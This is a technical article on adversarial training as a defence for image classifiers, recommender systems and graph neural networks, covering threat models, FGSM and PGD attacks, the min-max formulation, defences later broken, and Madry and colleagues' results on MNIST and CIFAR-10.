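# Adversarial training as a defence for image classifiers, recommender systems and graph models

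## Adversarial examples, attackers and the kinds of data they change

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model to inputs that an attacker, usually simulated, has altered to make the model fail. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. They later applied it to recommender systems, which choose products or films for a user, and to graph models, which work on sets of items joined by links, such as people in a social network. Much of the difficulty in judging the method outside images comes from how different altering a picture is from altering a list of friendships.

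A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Each training example comes with the right answer, and the loss measures how far the network's output is from that answer. The gradient of the loss lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter increases. In ordinary training, a program shifts every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with the next batch of examples until the average loss stops falling.

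The gradient of the loss can also be calculated with respect to the input pixels, with the parameters held fixed. It then gives the direction in which to change each pixel to increase the loss. Most attacks on image classifiers start from this gradient.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly changed so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. For each picture, they chose a wrong class and used an optimisation procedure to find the smallest change to the pixels that would make the network output that class. They succeeded with every picture they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of photographs, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled all the altered pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065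 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, too small for a viewer to notice.

Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial changes disrupt these networks far more than random noise does. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, random noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes roughly one sixteenth as strong brought accuracy to zero. A change computed on one network also often fooled another, even one trained on different images, though the rate varied from 2% to 87% of the digits depending on the pair of models. This transfer matters for security because an attacker can compute changes on a network of their own.

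The best-known adversarial example is an altered photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every value in the photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The image classifier GoogLeNet then mistook the panda for a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). Goodfellow and colleagues found the perturbation with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient.

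They explain that such small changes are enough because their effects add up. A network consists largely of weighted sums. If an attacker changes each input by a small amount ε in the direction of the sign of its weight, every change shifts the sum in the same direction, by a total of ε times the number of inputs times the average size of a weight. With 100,000 inputs, weights of average size 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the sum shifts by 7, although no single pixel has visibly changed. The effects of random noise mostly cancel out, which fits what Szegedy and colleagues saw. Errors caused by the attack also come with high confidence. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and gave its answers an average probability of 97.6%.

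More recent systems have the same weakness. In *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) attacked two models that answer questions about pictures, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision, and lowered the accuracy of both. The Llama model was less accurate on unaltered pictures but lost less accuracy under attack. The comparison covers only two models, but it suggests that accuracy on ordinary data is a poor guide to accuracy under attack.

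### Threat models

Calling a model robust means little without specifying the attacker. Security researchers do this with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker knows, wants and may change. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, argue that without a threat model, a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could refute a defence by replacing the photograph of the panda with one of a gibbon.

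Attackers have different aims. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a wrong answer the attacker chose in advance, as in the ostrich example. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware writer, for example, gains when a detector passes malware as harmless, but not when it flags a harmless program.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), the paper that gave adversarial training its standard form, defines what the attacker may change by attaching a set of allowed perturbations to each data point. The set might contain, for example, every change that moves each pixel by at most ε. This size limit is called the budget. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unperturbed data. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a named attack with a named budget, and a figure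 reported without them is close to meaningless.

Attackers' knowledge of the system they attack ranges from complete to almost none. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no such knowledge and can at most send inputs and read the outputs. Black-box attacks can still be effective. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an attacker can also build a substitute model, create adversarial examples with full knowledge of it, and rely on them to fool the target model too. Carlini and colleagues therefore hold defences to Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Under this principle, a defender should assume that the attacker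 knows how the defence works, and may keep secret only things that are easy to replace, such as a key or a freshly drawn random number.

Attacks also differ in when they happen. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model, as in the panda example. A poisoning attack changes the training data, so the damage is done before anyone uses the model.

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat the specific defence being tested. Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use, because existing attacks have been shown to work only against existing defences.

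The attacker in a threat model may not resemble real attackers. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing gradients.

### Measuring the size of a change

For images, the perturbation set usually contains every image within distance ε of the original, under a chosen measure of distance. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes three common measures. For example, if a three-pixel image changes by (0.03, −0.04, 0), the L∞ norm ("L-infinity") of the change is the largest change to any one pixel, ignoring sign, which is 0.04. The L2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The L0 measure is the number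 of pixels that changed, which is 2.

The choice of norm determines which changes an attacker can make. The change (0.04, 0.04, 0.04) has the same L∞ norm as before, but its L2 norm is about 0.07. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel as long as each change is small, while an L2 budget limits the combined size of the changes but allows most of it to fall on a few pixels. The gap between the two norms becomes large in real images. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and a shift of 0.031 in all of them has an L2 norm of about 1.7.

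No such measure matches human eyesight exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. Carlini and colleagues call these norm-bounded threat models highly limited, but defend their use because a model that fails against such simple attackers will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones. The converse does not hold, since a model that withstands every L∞ change of up to 0.031 may still misclassify a rotated image.

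### Pixels, user numbers and edges

All of this relies on pixel values being continuous, so that a pixel can change by a small amount. The gradient gives the attacker a direction, and a small step in that direction still leaves a picture of a panda. NIST lists this continuity as an advantage of images for the attacker and contrasts it with text, where no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad".

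A recommender takes a record of which users have bought, clicked on or rated which items, and produces for each user a short ranked list of items that the user has not yet tried. The record identifies users and items by number. The idea of a small change does not apply to these numbers, because users 412 and 413, for example, are different people with different tastes.

Researchers get around this in two ways. The first is to perturb the embedding, the learned vector into which the model turns each number to represent a user or item. An embedding is continuous, so researchers can shift it by ε just like a row of pixels. *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation* (He, He and colleagues, 2018) does this by perturbing the model's own parameters. The second is to change the record itself, for instance by adding invented users with invented ratings, which any outsider who can open accounts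 can attempt. Customers and sellers cannot directly edit the embeddings inside the operator's system, so resistance to perturbed embeddings is not by itself evidence of resistance to fraud.

A graph neural network (GNN) takes in a graph, a list of features for each node, and often the correct labels of a few nodes. It predicts a label for each of the other nodes, such as the topic of each paper in a citation network, from the node's own features and those of its neighbours. An edge between two nodes is either present or absent, so an attacker can add or delete a whole edge, such as a friendship in a social network, but cannot change it by a small fraction.

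In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) defined a threat model for graphs. Their budget limits the number of edges the attacker adds or removes plus the number of yes-or-no features the attacker flips, much as an L0 budget limits the number of pixels changed in an image. It is harder to judge whether anyone would notice the change, because nobody can check a large graph by eye. They therefore also required the altered graph to keep a similar distribution of links per node, reasoning that a very different distribution would reveal the attack.

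Graphs allow a further kind of attack that is not possible on single images. Because the model's output for each node depends on neighbouring nodes, an attacker can change a node's predicted label without altering the node itself. Zügner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and manipulates them so that the model misjudges another account that the fraudster does not control.

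Evasion and poisoning are also harder to separate on graphs. In the usual set-up, called transductive learning, the nodes to be classified are already part of the graph during training, so tampering with them before training also changes the training data. In inductive learning, the test nodes are new to the model. An attack that looks strong against a fixed model may look different once the model is retrained on the altered graph, so a study of graph attacks has to make clear whether it tested a fixed model or a retrained one.

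### Defences that failed

Between 2015 and 2018 researchers proposed many defences for image classifiers, most of which did not last. Defensive distillation is the standard example. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network, recorded the probabilities it gave each class, and then trained a second network of the same shape on those probabilities instead of the plain labels. In both rounds of training they divided the network's raw scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. They set the temperature back to 1 when using the trained network. The success rate of their attack fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

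The defence had mainly made the gradient unusable for attacks, without removing the adversarial examples. A network trained with its scores divided by 100 learns to produce scores about 100 times larger. Without the division, the probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that the gradient often rounds to exactly zero in computer arithmetic and no longer shows an attacker how to change the image. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) scaled the scores back down, made two other minor changes to a standard attack, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. With the new attacks in their longer paper, they reached 100% on both datasets under all three distance measures.

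Other groups tried to detect adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such methods and defeated them all. One method, which trained the network with an extra class for adversarial inputs, caught 98.5% of the attacks on MNIST when the attacker ignored the defence. When Carlini and Wagner aimed the attack at the defended network, it succeeded every time, and the average L2 size of the change needed rose only from 2.05 to 2.26.

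*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference, whose developers all claimed they could withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradients that were missing, random or otherwise useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Researchers have continued to propose defences and break them. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of testing methods, lists among the defences broken in 2025 a family that cleans each picture with an image-generating model before classifying it.

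The original measurements in these cases were not necessarily wrong. Papernot and colleagues' 0.45% applied to one attack, but readers took it as a property of the network. Mądry and colleagues complained that earlier work of this kind gave no good understanding of what it guaranteed. When a paper states a perturbation set, its claim covers every change in that set, so a single counterexample can refute it. Athalye and colleagues could reach a clear verdict because they stayed within the limits stated in each paper.

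The two defences that did not depend on broken gradients were both forms of adversarial training. The network built by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change every pixel value by up to 0.031. This is modest, since an undefended network classifies about 95% of the unaltered images correctly, but the new attacks did not disprove what Mądry and colleagues had claimed for their network.

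## The min-max formulation and projected gradient descent

Mądry and colleagues added an attacker to ordinary training. Before the program measures the loss on an image, the attacker makes whichever allowed change to the image raises the loss most. Training then lowers the average of these worst losses. The approach is still in use almost a decade later, and *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes adversarial training as one of the most effective ways to make a deep network robust.

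### The worst-case loss

In symbols, Mądry and colleagues set out to solve

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's parameters, x is an input and y is its correct label. The perturbation δ comes from S, the set of allowed changes to the input. L is the loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct class. E is the average over all the examples the network might meet, which is estimated from the training examples. So ρ(θ) is the network's average loss when the attacker always finds the most damaging allowed change. Minimising ρ(θ) is a min-max problem, also called a saddle-point problem.

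The maximum is inside the average, so the attacker picks a separate perturbation for every image, knowing θ. The inner maximisation finds that perturbation while θ stays fixed, which is the same task as attacking a finished network. The outer minimisation is the training, which adjusts θ so that the loss stays low even after the attack.

Training on images with random noise of the same size takes less computation, but it barely helped when Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on MNIST. FGSM had fooled their ordinary network 89.4% of the time. Training with two kinds of random noise left the error rate at 86.2% and 90.4%, while training on FGSM examples cut it to 17.9%. Random noise rarely makes an image much harder for the network to classify, and it makes some images easier.

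### Earlier versions of the idea

Mądry and colleagues trace their min-max formula to the statistician Abraham Wald, who from 1939 studied decision rules that minimise the maximum risk. Robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics, applies the same principle to problems with uncertain data. It assumes that the true data lie in an "uncertainty set" and looks for the solution whose worst result across that set is best.

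Two groups brought this to neural networks. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, gave almost the same min-max formula. Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, derived it from robust optimisation, with an uncertainty set around each training image as S. Both approximated the inner maximisation with a single step. Huang and colleagues also proposed perturbing the output of a network's early layers instead of the image, much as later work on recommenders perturbs embeddings instead of user IDs.

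In these early papers, adversarial training was meant to improve accuracy as well as security. Goodfellow and colleagues had lowered the error of one MNIST network on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84% by adding FGSM examples to its training, and Shaham and colleagues also reported better accuracy on the original test data. Robust optimisation gives a reason to expect this, because some worst-case problems have the same solutions as ordinary problems with a penalty on large parameters, a standard way to help a model generalise. A gain on clean data is therefore not evidence that a model will withstand an attack.

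In 2017, Mądry and colleagues made the first serious attempt at the inner problem. Shaham and colleagues had called an exact solution intractable. Mądry and colleagues took many steps from random starting points and argued from experiments that the runs reach similar losses. They also tested their networks against attacks besides FGSM, because accuracy under FGSM alone can be misleading. Shaham and colleagues had reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.7, but that figure reflected the weakness of the attack. An attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale of 0 to 1, can turn any picture into the same uniform grey, which no classifier can label correctly except by luck.

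### One step or many

FGSM comes from treating the loss as a straight line near the image. On that assumption, a small perturbation changes the loss by the sum, over all pixels, of the pixel's gradient times the change in the pixel. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the sum is largest when every pixel moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign:

x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Huang and colleagues worked out the best steps for other budgets. Under an L2 budget, the best step follows the gradient itself, scaled to length ε. If the budget limits the sum of the absolute changes, the best step uses all of it on the pixel with the largest gradient.

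Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ).

Here xₜ is the altered image after t steps and α is the step size. The projection Π replaces a point outside the perturbation set with the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value is moved back to that limit. Programs usually also keep each pixel within the valid range. Despite its name, PGD performs gradient ascent here, because the attacker wants to increase the loss. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already used repeated FGSM steps, but Mądry and colleagues, unlike them, found that training against such an attack gave resistance to it.

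PGD starts from a random point in the perturbation set around the image, so that the attack does not always explore the same part of the set. During training, Mądry and colleagues ran it once per image in each pass through the data, since the next pass would use a new starting point. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, they used 7 steps of 2 with ε = 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or about 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1. In both cases the steps add up to more than ε, so the attack can reach the edge of the set from the original image.

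### A worked example

A linear classifier with weights (2, −1) computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and predicts the label +1 if the score is positive and −1 if negative. For the input (0.5, 0.2), whose true label is +1, the score is 0.8. The logistic loss, which is the cross-entropy for two classes, is log(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.371.

Let ε = 0.1, so the attacker can reach any point with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The loss rises when x₁ falls or x₂ grows, so FGSM moves to (0.4, 0.3). The score drops by 0.3 to 0.5, and the loss rises to about 0.474. The drop in score equals ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.1 × (2 + 1), and no other allowed point gives a lower score.

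PGD with steps of 0.06, started from the original input to keep the numbers simple, arrives at the same corner:

| Stage | Point | Score | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.80 | 0.371 |
| After step 1 | (0.44, 0.26) | 0.62 | 0.430 |
| After step 2, before projection | (0.38, 0.32) | 0.44 | 0.497 |
| After step 2, with projection | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.50 | 0.474 |

The second step overshoots the budget in both inputs, and the projection brings them back to the limits. A random start anywhere in the square would lead to the same corner within four steps.

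One step is enough because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere in the square. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that FGSM is exact for every linear classifier of this kind. In their experiment, a model that told handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% after FGSM perturbed them with ε = 0.25.

A formula then replaces the inner maximisation. The worst-case loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), with m = ys − ε‖w‖₁, where y is the true label, s is the model's score and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The term ε‖w‖₁ penalises large weights, as an ordinary weight penalty does, but it acts inside the loss. Once the model classifies an example by a wide margin, the loss is close to zero and the penalty on that example has little effect, whereas an ordinary weight penalty applies whatever the margin. In experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues,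 a network learned MNIST well with adversarial training at ε = 0.25, but an ordinary penalty on its first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 left it with an error above 5% on its own training set.

The loss of a neural network is curved, so the gradient at the original image may be a poor guide to the loss further away. Suppose that changing one pixel by δ changes the loss by δ − 10δ², with δ between −0.1 and 0.1. The slope at zero is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 0.1, where the loss is the same as at the start. PGD with steps of 0.02 reaches 0.06, where the slope is negative, and then alternates between 0.04 and 0.06, on either side of the peak at 0.05. On a surface with several peaks, PGD can still stop at a lower one, depending on where it starts.

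Training on a one-step attack can make this problem worse, because a network can reduce its training loss by curving the loss surface near the training images so that a single step no longer finds strong adversarial examples. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), describes a sign of this effect in networks trained on FGSM examples, which withstood white-box attacks better than black-box ones. As with defensive distillation, the network's own gradients had become a poor guide for an attacker, but adversarial examples made with another network's gradients still fooled it.

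### The training loop and its cost

Put together, PGD training repeats the following steps until the loss on the attacked images stops falling:

1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point in its perturbation set.
3. With the parameters fixed, take k PGD steps on each image, projecting after each one.
4. Calculate the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
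5. Calculate the gradient of this loss with respect to the parameters, and move the parameters a small step against it.
6. Discard the altered images and start again with the next batch.

The network trains only on altered images. Goodfellow and colleagues had instead weighted the losses on the original and altered images equally. Both methods generate new adversarial examples for every batch, because examples that fooled the network earlier in training may no longer do so.

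Step 3 takes most of the computation. To get a gradient, a program runs the image forward through the network and then works backward through the layers. Ordinary training does this once per batch. Shaham and colleagues did it twice, once for their one-step attack and once for the parameters, and expected training to take twice as long. Similarly, k steps of PGD need k + 1 gradient calculations per batch. Training with the CIFAR-10 settings of Mądry and colleagues therefore takes about 8 times as much computation as usual, and with their MNIST settings about 41 times as much.

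### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 treats the altered image as fixed. But the most damaging perturbation changes with the parameters, so a step that helps against the old perturbation might help the attacker find a more damaging one. Goodfellow and colleagues had noticed that the gradient in FGSM training does not account for how the attacker will react to new parameters.

Danskin's theorem, a 1960s result about functions defined as maxima, gives conditions under which training can ignore the attacker's reaction to a change in the parameters. If the loss changes smoothly with the parameters, the perturbation set is closed and bounded, and exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at x + δ*, with δ* held fixed. Because δ* is already the best choice, the attacker gains almost nothing by adjusting it after a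 very small change in the parameters.

The linear example confirms this. At the worst point, (0.4, 0.3), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is about −0.378 × (0.4, 0.3). Differentiating the formula for the worst-case loss gives the same vector. A step of size 1 against this gradient changes the weights from (2, −1) to about (2.151, −0.887). Even when the attacker chooses again from the whole square, the worst-case loss falls from 0.474 to 0.439.

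Most real networks violate the theorem's conditions because they contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the loss has kinks. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink.

PGD finds only an approximate maximum, and this objection is harder to dismiss. One answer is that a local peak is the true maximum of some smaller region, so the parameter step at least lowers the loss at the adversarial example PGD found, though a worse example may remain elsewhere in the set. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the step can be misleading if the attack falls far short of the maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply, but finds that the method works well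 in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary that omits the requirement of a single best perturbation. It says that at any maximiser, a step against the gradient lowers the worst-case loss, provided the gradient is not zero. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed that this is false. Cevher, in the lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, gives a counterexample with one parameter. Let the loss be θδ, with δ between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is the absolute value of θ. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser. For δ = 1 the gradient is 1, and a step against it makes θ negative, which raises the worst-case loss from zero. In their proof, Mądry and colleagues had shown that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient and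 inferred that it falls in the opposite direction, but at a kink it can rise in both directions.

In that example, θ = 0 is already the best possible value, so no step could have helped, but the same problem can occur where improvement is possible. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and their loss gradients with respect to two parameters are (1, 2) and (1, −2). A small step against (1, 2) lowers the loss for the first perturbation but raises it for the second, so the worst-case loss goes up. A step against the average of the two gradients, (1, 0), lowers both. Latorre and colleagues used this idea in a training method called Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which collects several adversarial examples for the same data. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which adapts DDi to language models, explains that the method searches for the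 best weighted combination of these examples' gradients.

Near-ties seem to be common, since Cevher shows that PGD runs from different starting points end far apart at similar losses. In the early stages of training on CIFAR-10, DDi made networks robust faster and more steadily than PGD. But PGD gave better results on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a widely used layer that rescales the signals inside the network. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain this. The case for the PGD training step on such networks therefore rests on experiments, in which the loss on attacked images falls.

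### What a small worst-case loss would guarantee

The min-max formula is attractive because a good enough solution would protect against every attack within the budget. If the cross-entropy on an image is below log 2, about 0.693, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half and so classifies the image correctly. If the maximum loss over the whole perturbation set is below 0.693, no allowed change to the image can cause an error. The linear classifier above meets this standard, with a worst-case loss of 0.474.

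A small average gives a weaker but still useful guarantee. If the true worst-case loss averages 0.07, at most about 10% of images can have a worst-case loss above 0.693, since a larger share would push the average above 0.07. This guarantee applies only to the images in the average, so a low average on training images is weaker evidence about new ones.

PGD cannot provide either guarantee for a neural network. The loss it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a low value may only mean that the attack missed a perturbation with higher loss. A network's accuracy under PGD is therefore an upper bound on its accuracy against the best possible attacker.

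Mądry and colleagues conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much higher losses than PGD does, so a network that resists PGD would resist all such attacks. They compared this with cryptography, which defends against attackers with limited computing time. Their evidence was that PGD runs from many random starts reached similar losses, though they acknowledged that this does not rule out isolated peaks where the loss is much higher.

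### An attacker who aims at errors

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that the attacker maximises the wrong quantity. The defender cares about classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Because the error jumps between these values, it has no useful gradient, so researchers train on cross-entropy instead. Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can limit the error by lowering the cross-entropy. But when the attacker raises the cross-entropy, the error may not change.

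For example, suppose an attacker targeting a ten-class classifier can choose between two outcomes. In the first, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The cross-entropy loss is about 2.21, but the answer is still right. In the second, the correct class gets 0.49 and a wrong class 0.51, so the loss is only about 0.71 but the answer is wrong. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first outcome and fail to cause a misclassification.

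Robey and colleagues also show that the conflict can arise within an ordinary budget. Their classifier has three classes with scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and the input (0, −1) belongs to the class with score −x₂. The attacker may move the input by an L2 distance of up to 0.8. Within that distance, the cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it is 0.97. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still right. At (0.57, −0.43) the loss is only 0.92, but the scores are about 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier is wrong. This cannot happen with two classes, because the loss then rises exactly when the score moves towards the wrong label.

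Their alternative gives the attacker and defender different objectives, so they call it a non-zero-sum game. The attacker maximises the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct class. A positive margin means the input is misclassified, so finding the true maximum produces an error whenever one is possible. Their attack, called BETA (for "best targeted attack"), tries to maximise the margin for each wrong class separately and keeps the perturbation with the largest result. The defender then trains on that perturbation with the usual cross-entropy loss. This corrects the attacker's objective, but BETA can still get stuck at a local maximum.

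Huang and colleagues had come close to this in 2015. One of their attacks targeted the easiest wrong class to reach. It did slightly more damage than an attack based on the loss, but it needed more computation as the number of classes grew, so they left it out of training to save time.

Robey and colleagues tested BETA on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. A network trained with ten-step PGD kept 45.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 43.6% under ten steps of BETA, so the cross-entropy attack had overstated its robustness by 2.3 points. They also attacked nine of the most robust published networks. BETA's estimates differed by 0.03 to 0.17 points from those of AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, and took about a fifth of the time. But an existing targeted version of PGD, with the same number of steps, matched or very slightly beat BETA on all nine, so the results support targeting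 specific wrong classes more than they support BETA itself.

The benefit of training with BETA depended on when training stopped. In PGD training, robust accuracy often peaks and then declines, which is known as robust overfitting. At the end of training, the PGD network kept 39.5% accuracy under the 40-step attack, and the network trained with ten-step BETA kept 45.0%. Under APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the gap was much smaller, at 42.6% against 44.1%. When Robey and colleagues used held-out data to choose when to stop, the two networks were about equally accurate under APGD, at 44.4% and 44.3%, though the BETA network was 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. With ten classes, BETA runs an attack towards each of the nine wrong ones, so it needs about nine times as many gradient calculations as PGD with the same number of steps.

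## What Madry et al. found on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Training against PGD protects a network only if PGD finds perturbations close to the worst ones. Mądry and colleagues could not calculate the worst perturbations, so they checked whether PGD's result depended on where it started. They then trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, attacked them in several ways, and invited other researchers to attack them too.

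### The loss landscape around an image

Mądry and colleagues took five test images from each dataset and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the perturbation set around each image until the loss stopped rising. They did this on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The loss levelled off after a small number of steps, and the final values for any one image and network lay close together, with no outliers. These values were much lower on the adversarially trained networks.

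The runs ended at different points, with an L2 distance between them about equal to that expected between two random points in the set. For a CIFAR-10 image, that is roughly 1.4, while a corner of the set, its farthest point, is about 1.7 from the original image. The angles between the maxima were close to 90°, as is typical of unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions. The loss was lower halfway between two maxima, so they were separate peaks, but it was still well above the loss at a random point. Some perturbations even pointed against the gradient at the original image, which FGSM perturbations never do.

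### The first-order conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from these results that a network robust to PGD resists every first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients. If 100,000 PGD runs from different starting points all reach about the same loss, another gradient-based attack will probably not do much better. They expected even stronger protection against black-box attackers, who have less information.

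The runs cannot rule out isolated higher peaks. If PGD reaches a peak from 3 in every 100,000 starting points, there is about a 5% chance that all 100,000 runs miss it. If PGD reaches it from only 1 in a million, the chance is 90%. Ten images are also a small sample.

Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, found that different random starting points gave similar outputs on a robust CIFAR-10 network, with an average distance of 0.38 between them. The average rose to 6.41 when they first took two gradient steps that pushed the outputs in a random direction. The 100,000 runs may therefore have explored much less of the network's behaviour than one would expect from so many runs.

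The runs also shared a fixed step size, so they could all have stopped below the maximum loss for the same reason. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks with 1,000 steps of PGD with momentum, at seven step sizes. The loss tended to level off too low at every step size. Their variant, APGD, which halves its step size when progress stalls and restarts from the best point so far, reached a higher loss on both networks. According to *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025), a strong PGD attack may need thousands of steps to measure robustness accurately.

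*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (2020) offers limited theoretical support for PGD. It proves that PGD ends close to a local maximum of the loss if the perturbation budget is small and the network is wide enough. The required width grows with the number of inputs to the power 2.5. For a 784-pixel MNIST image, that is about 17 million units multiplied by an unspecified constant. The theorem does not establish how that local maximum compares with the global one.

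### Network size

Robust classification needs a more complicated boundary between classes. A straight line that separates two groups of points may still cut through the squares around them that contain the perturbations allowed by an L∞ budget, so the boundary has to bend to keep each square on one side.

Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a very small convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors, called filters, across the image. It had two filters in its first layer, four in its second, and 64 units after that. They then doubled its size four times. Small networks trained against PGD with ε = 0.3 gave the same answer for every image, although they were accurate after ordinary training. Larger networks learned to classify the attacked digits.

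On CIFAR-10, Madry et al. compared a standard residual network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The table gives both networks' accuracy on test images, with ε = 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

| Training | Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Standard | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On FGSM examples | Standard | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
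| On FGSM examples | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD examples | Standard | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| On PGD examples | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points but accuracy under PGD by only 2.1. It had a far larger effect on the training images, cutting the average loss under attack from 1.11 to 0.0218. A loss that low means the wide network misclassified at most about 3% of the attacked training images. On test images, its accuracy under the same seven-step attack was 50.0%. Madry and colleagues expected still larger networks to do better, but the wide network could already fit its training data, and most of its remaining errors came from failing to generalise to new images.

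### Label leaking

The networks trained on FGSM examples were more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, although an effective attack should lower accuracy. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and a single step produces such a narrow range of perturbations that a network can learn to recognise them and infer the label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already described this problem, known as label leaking.

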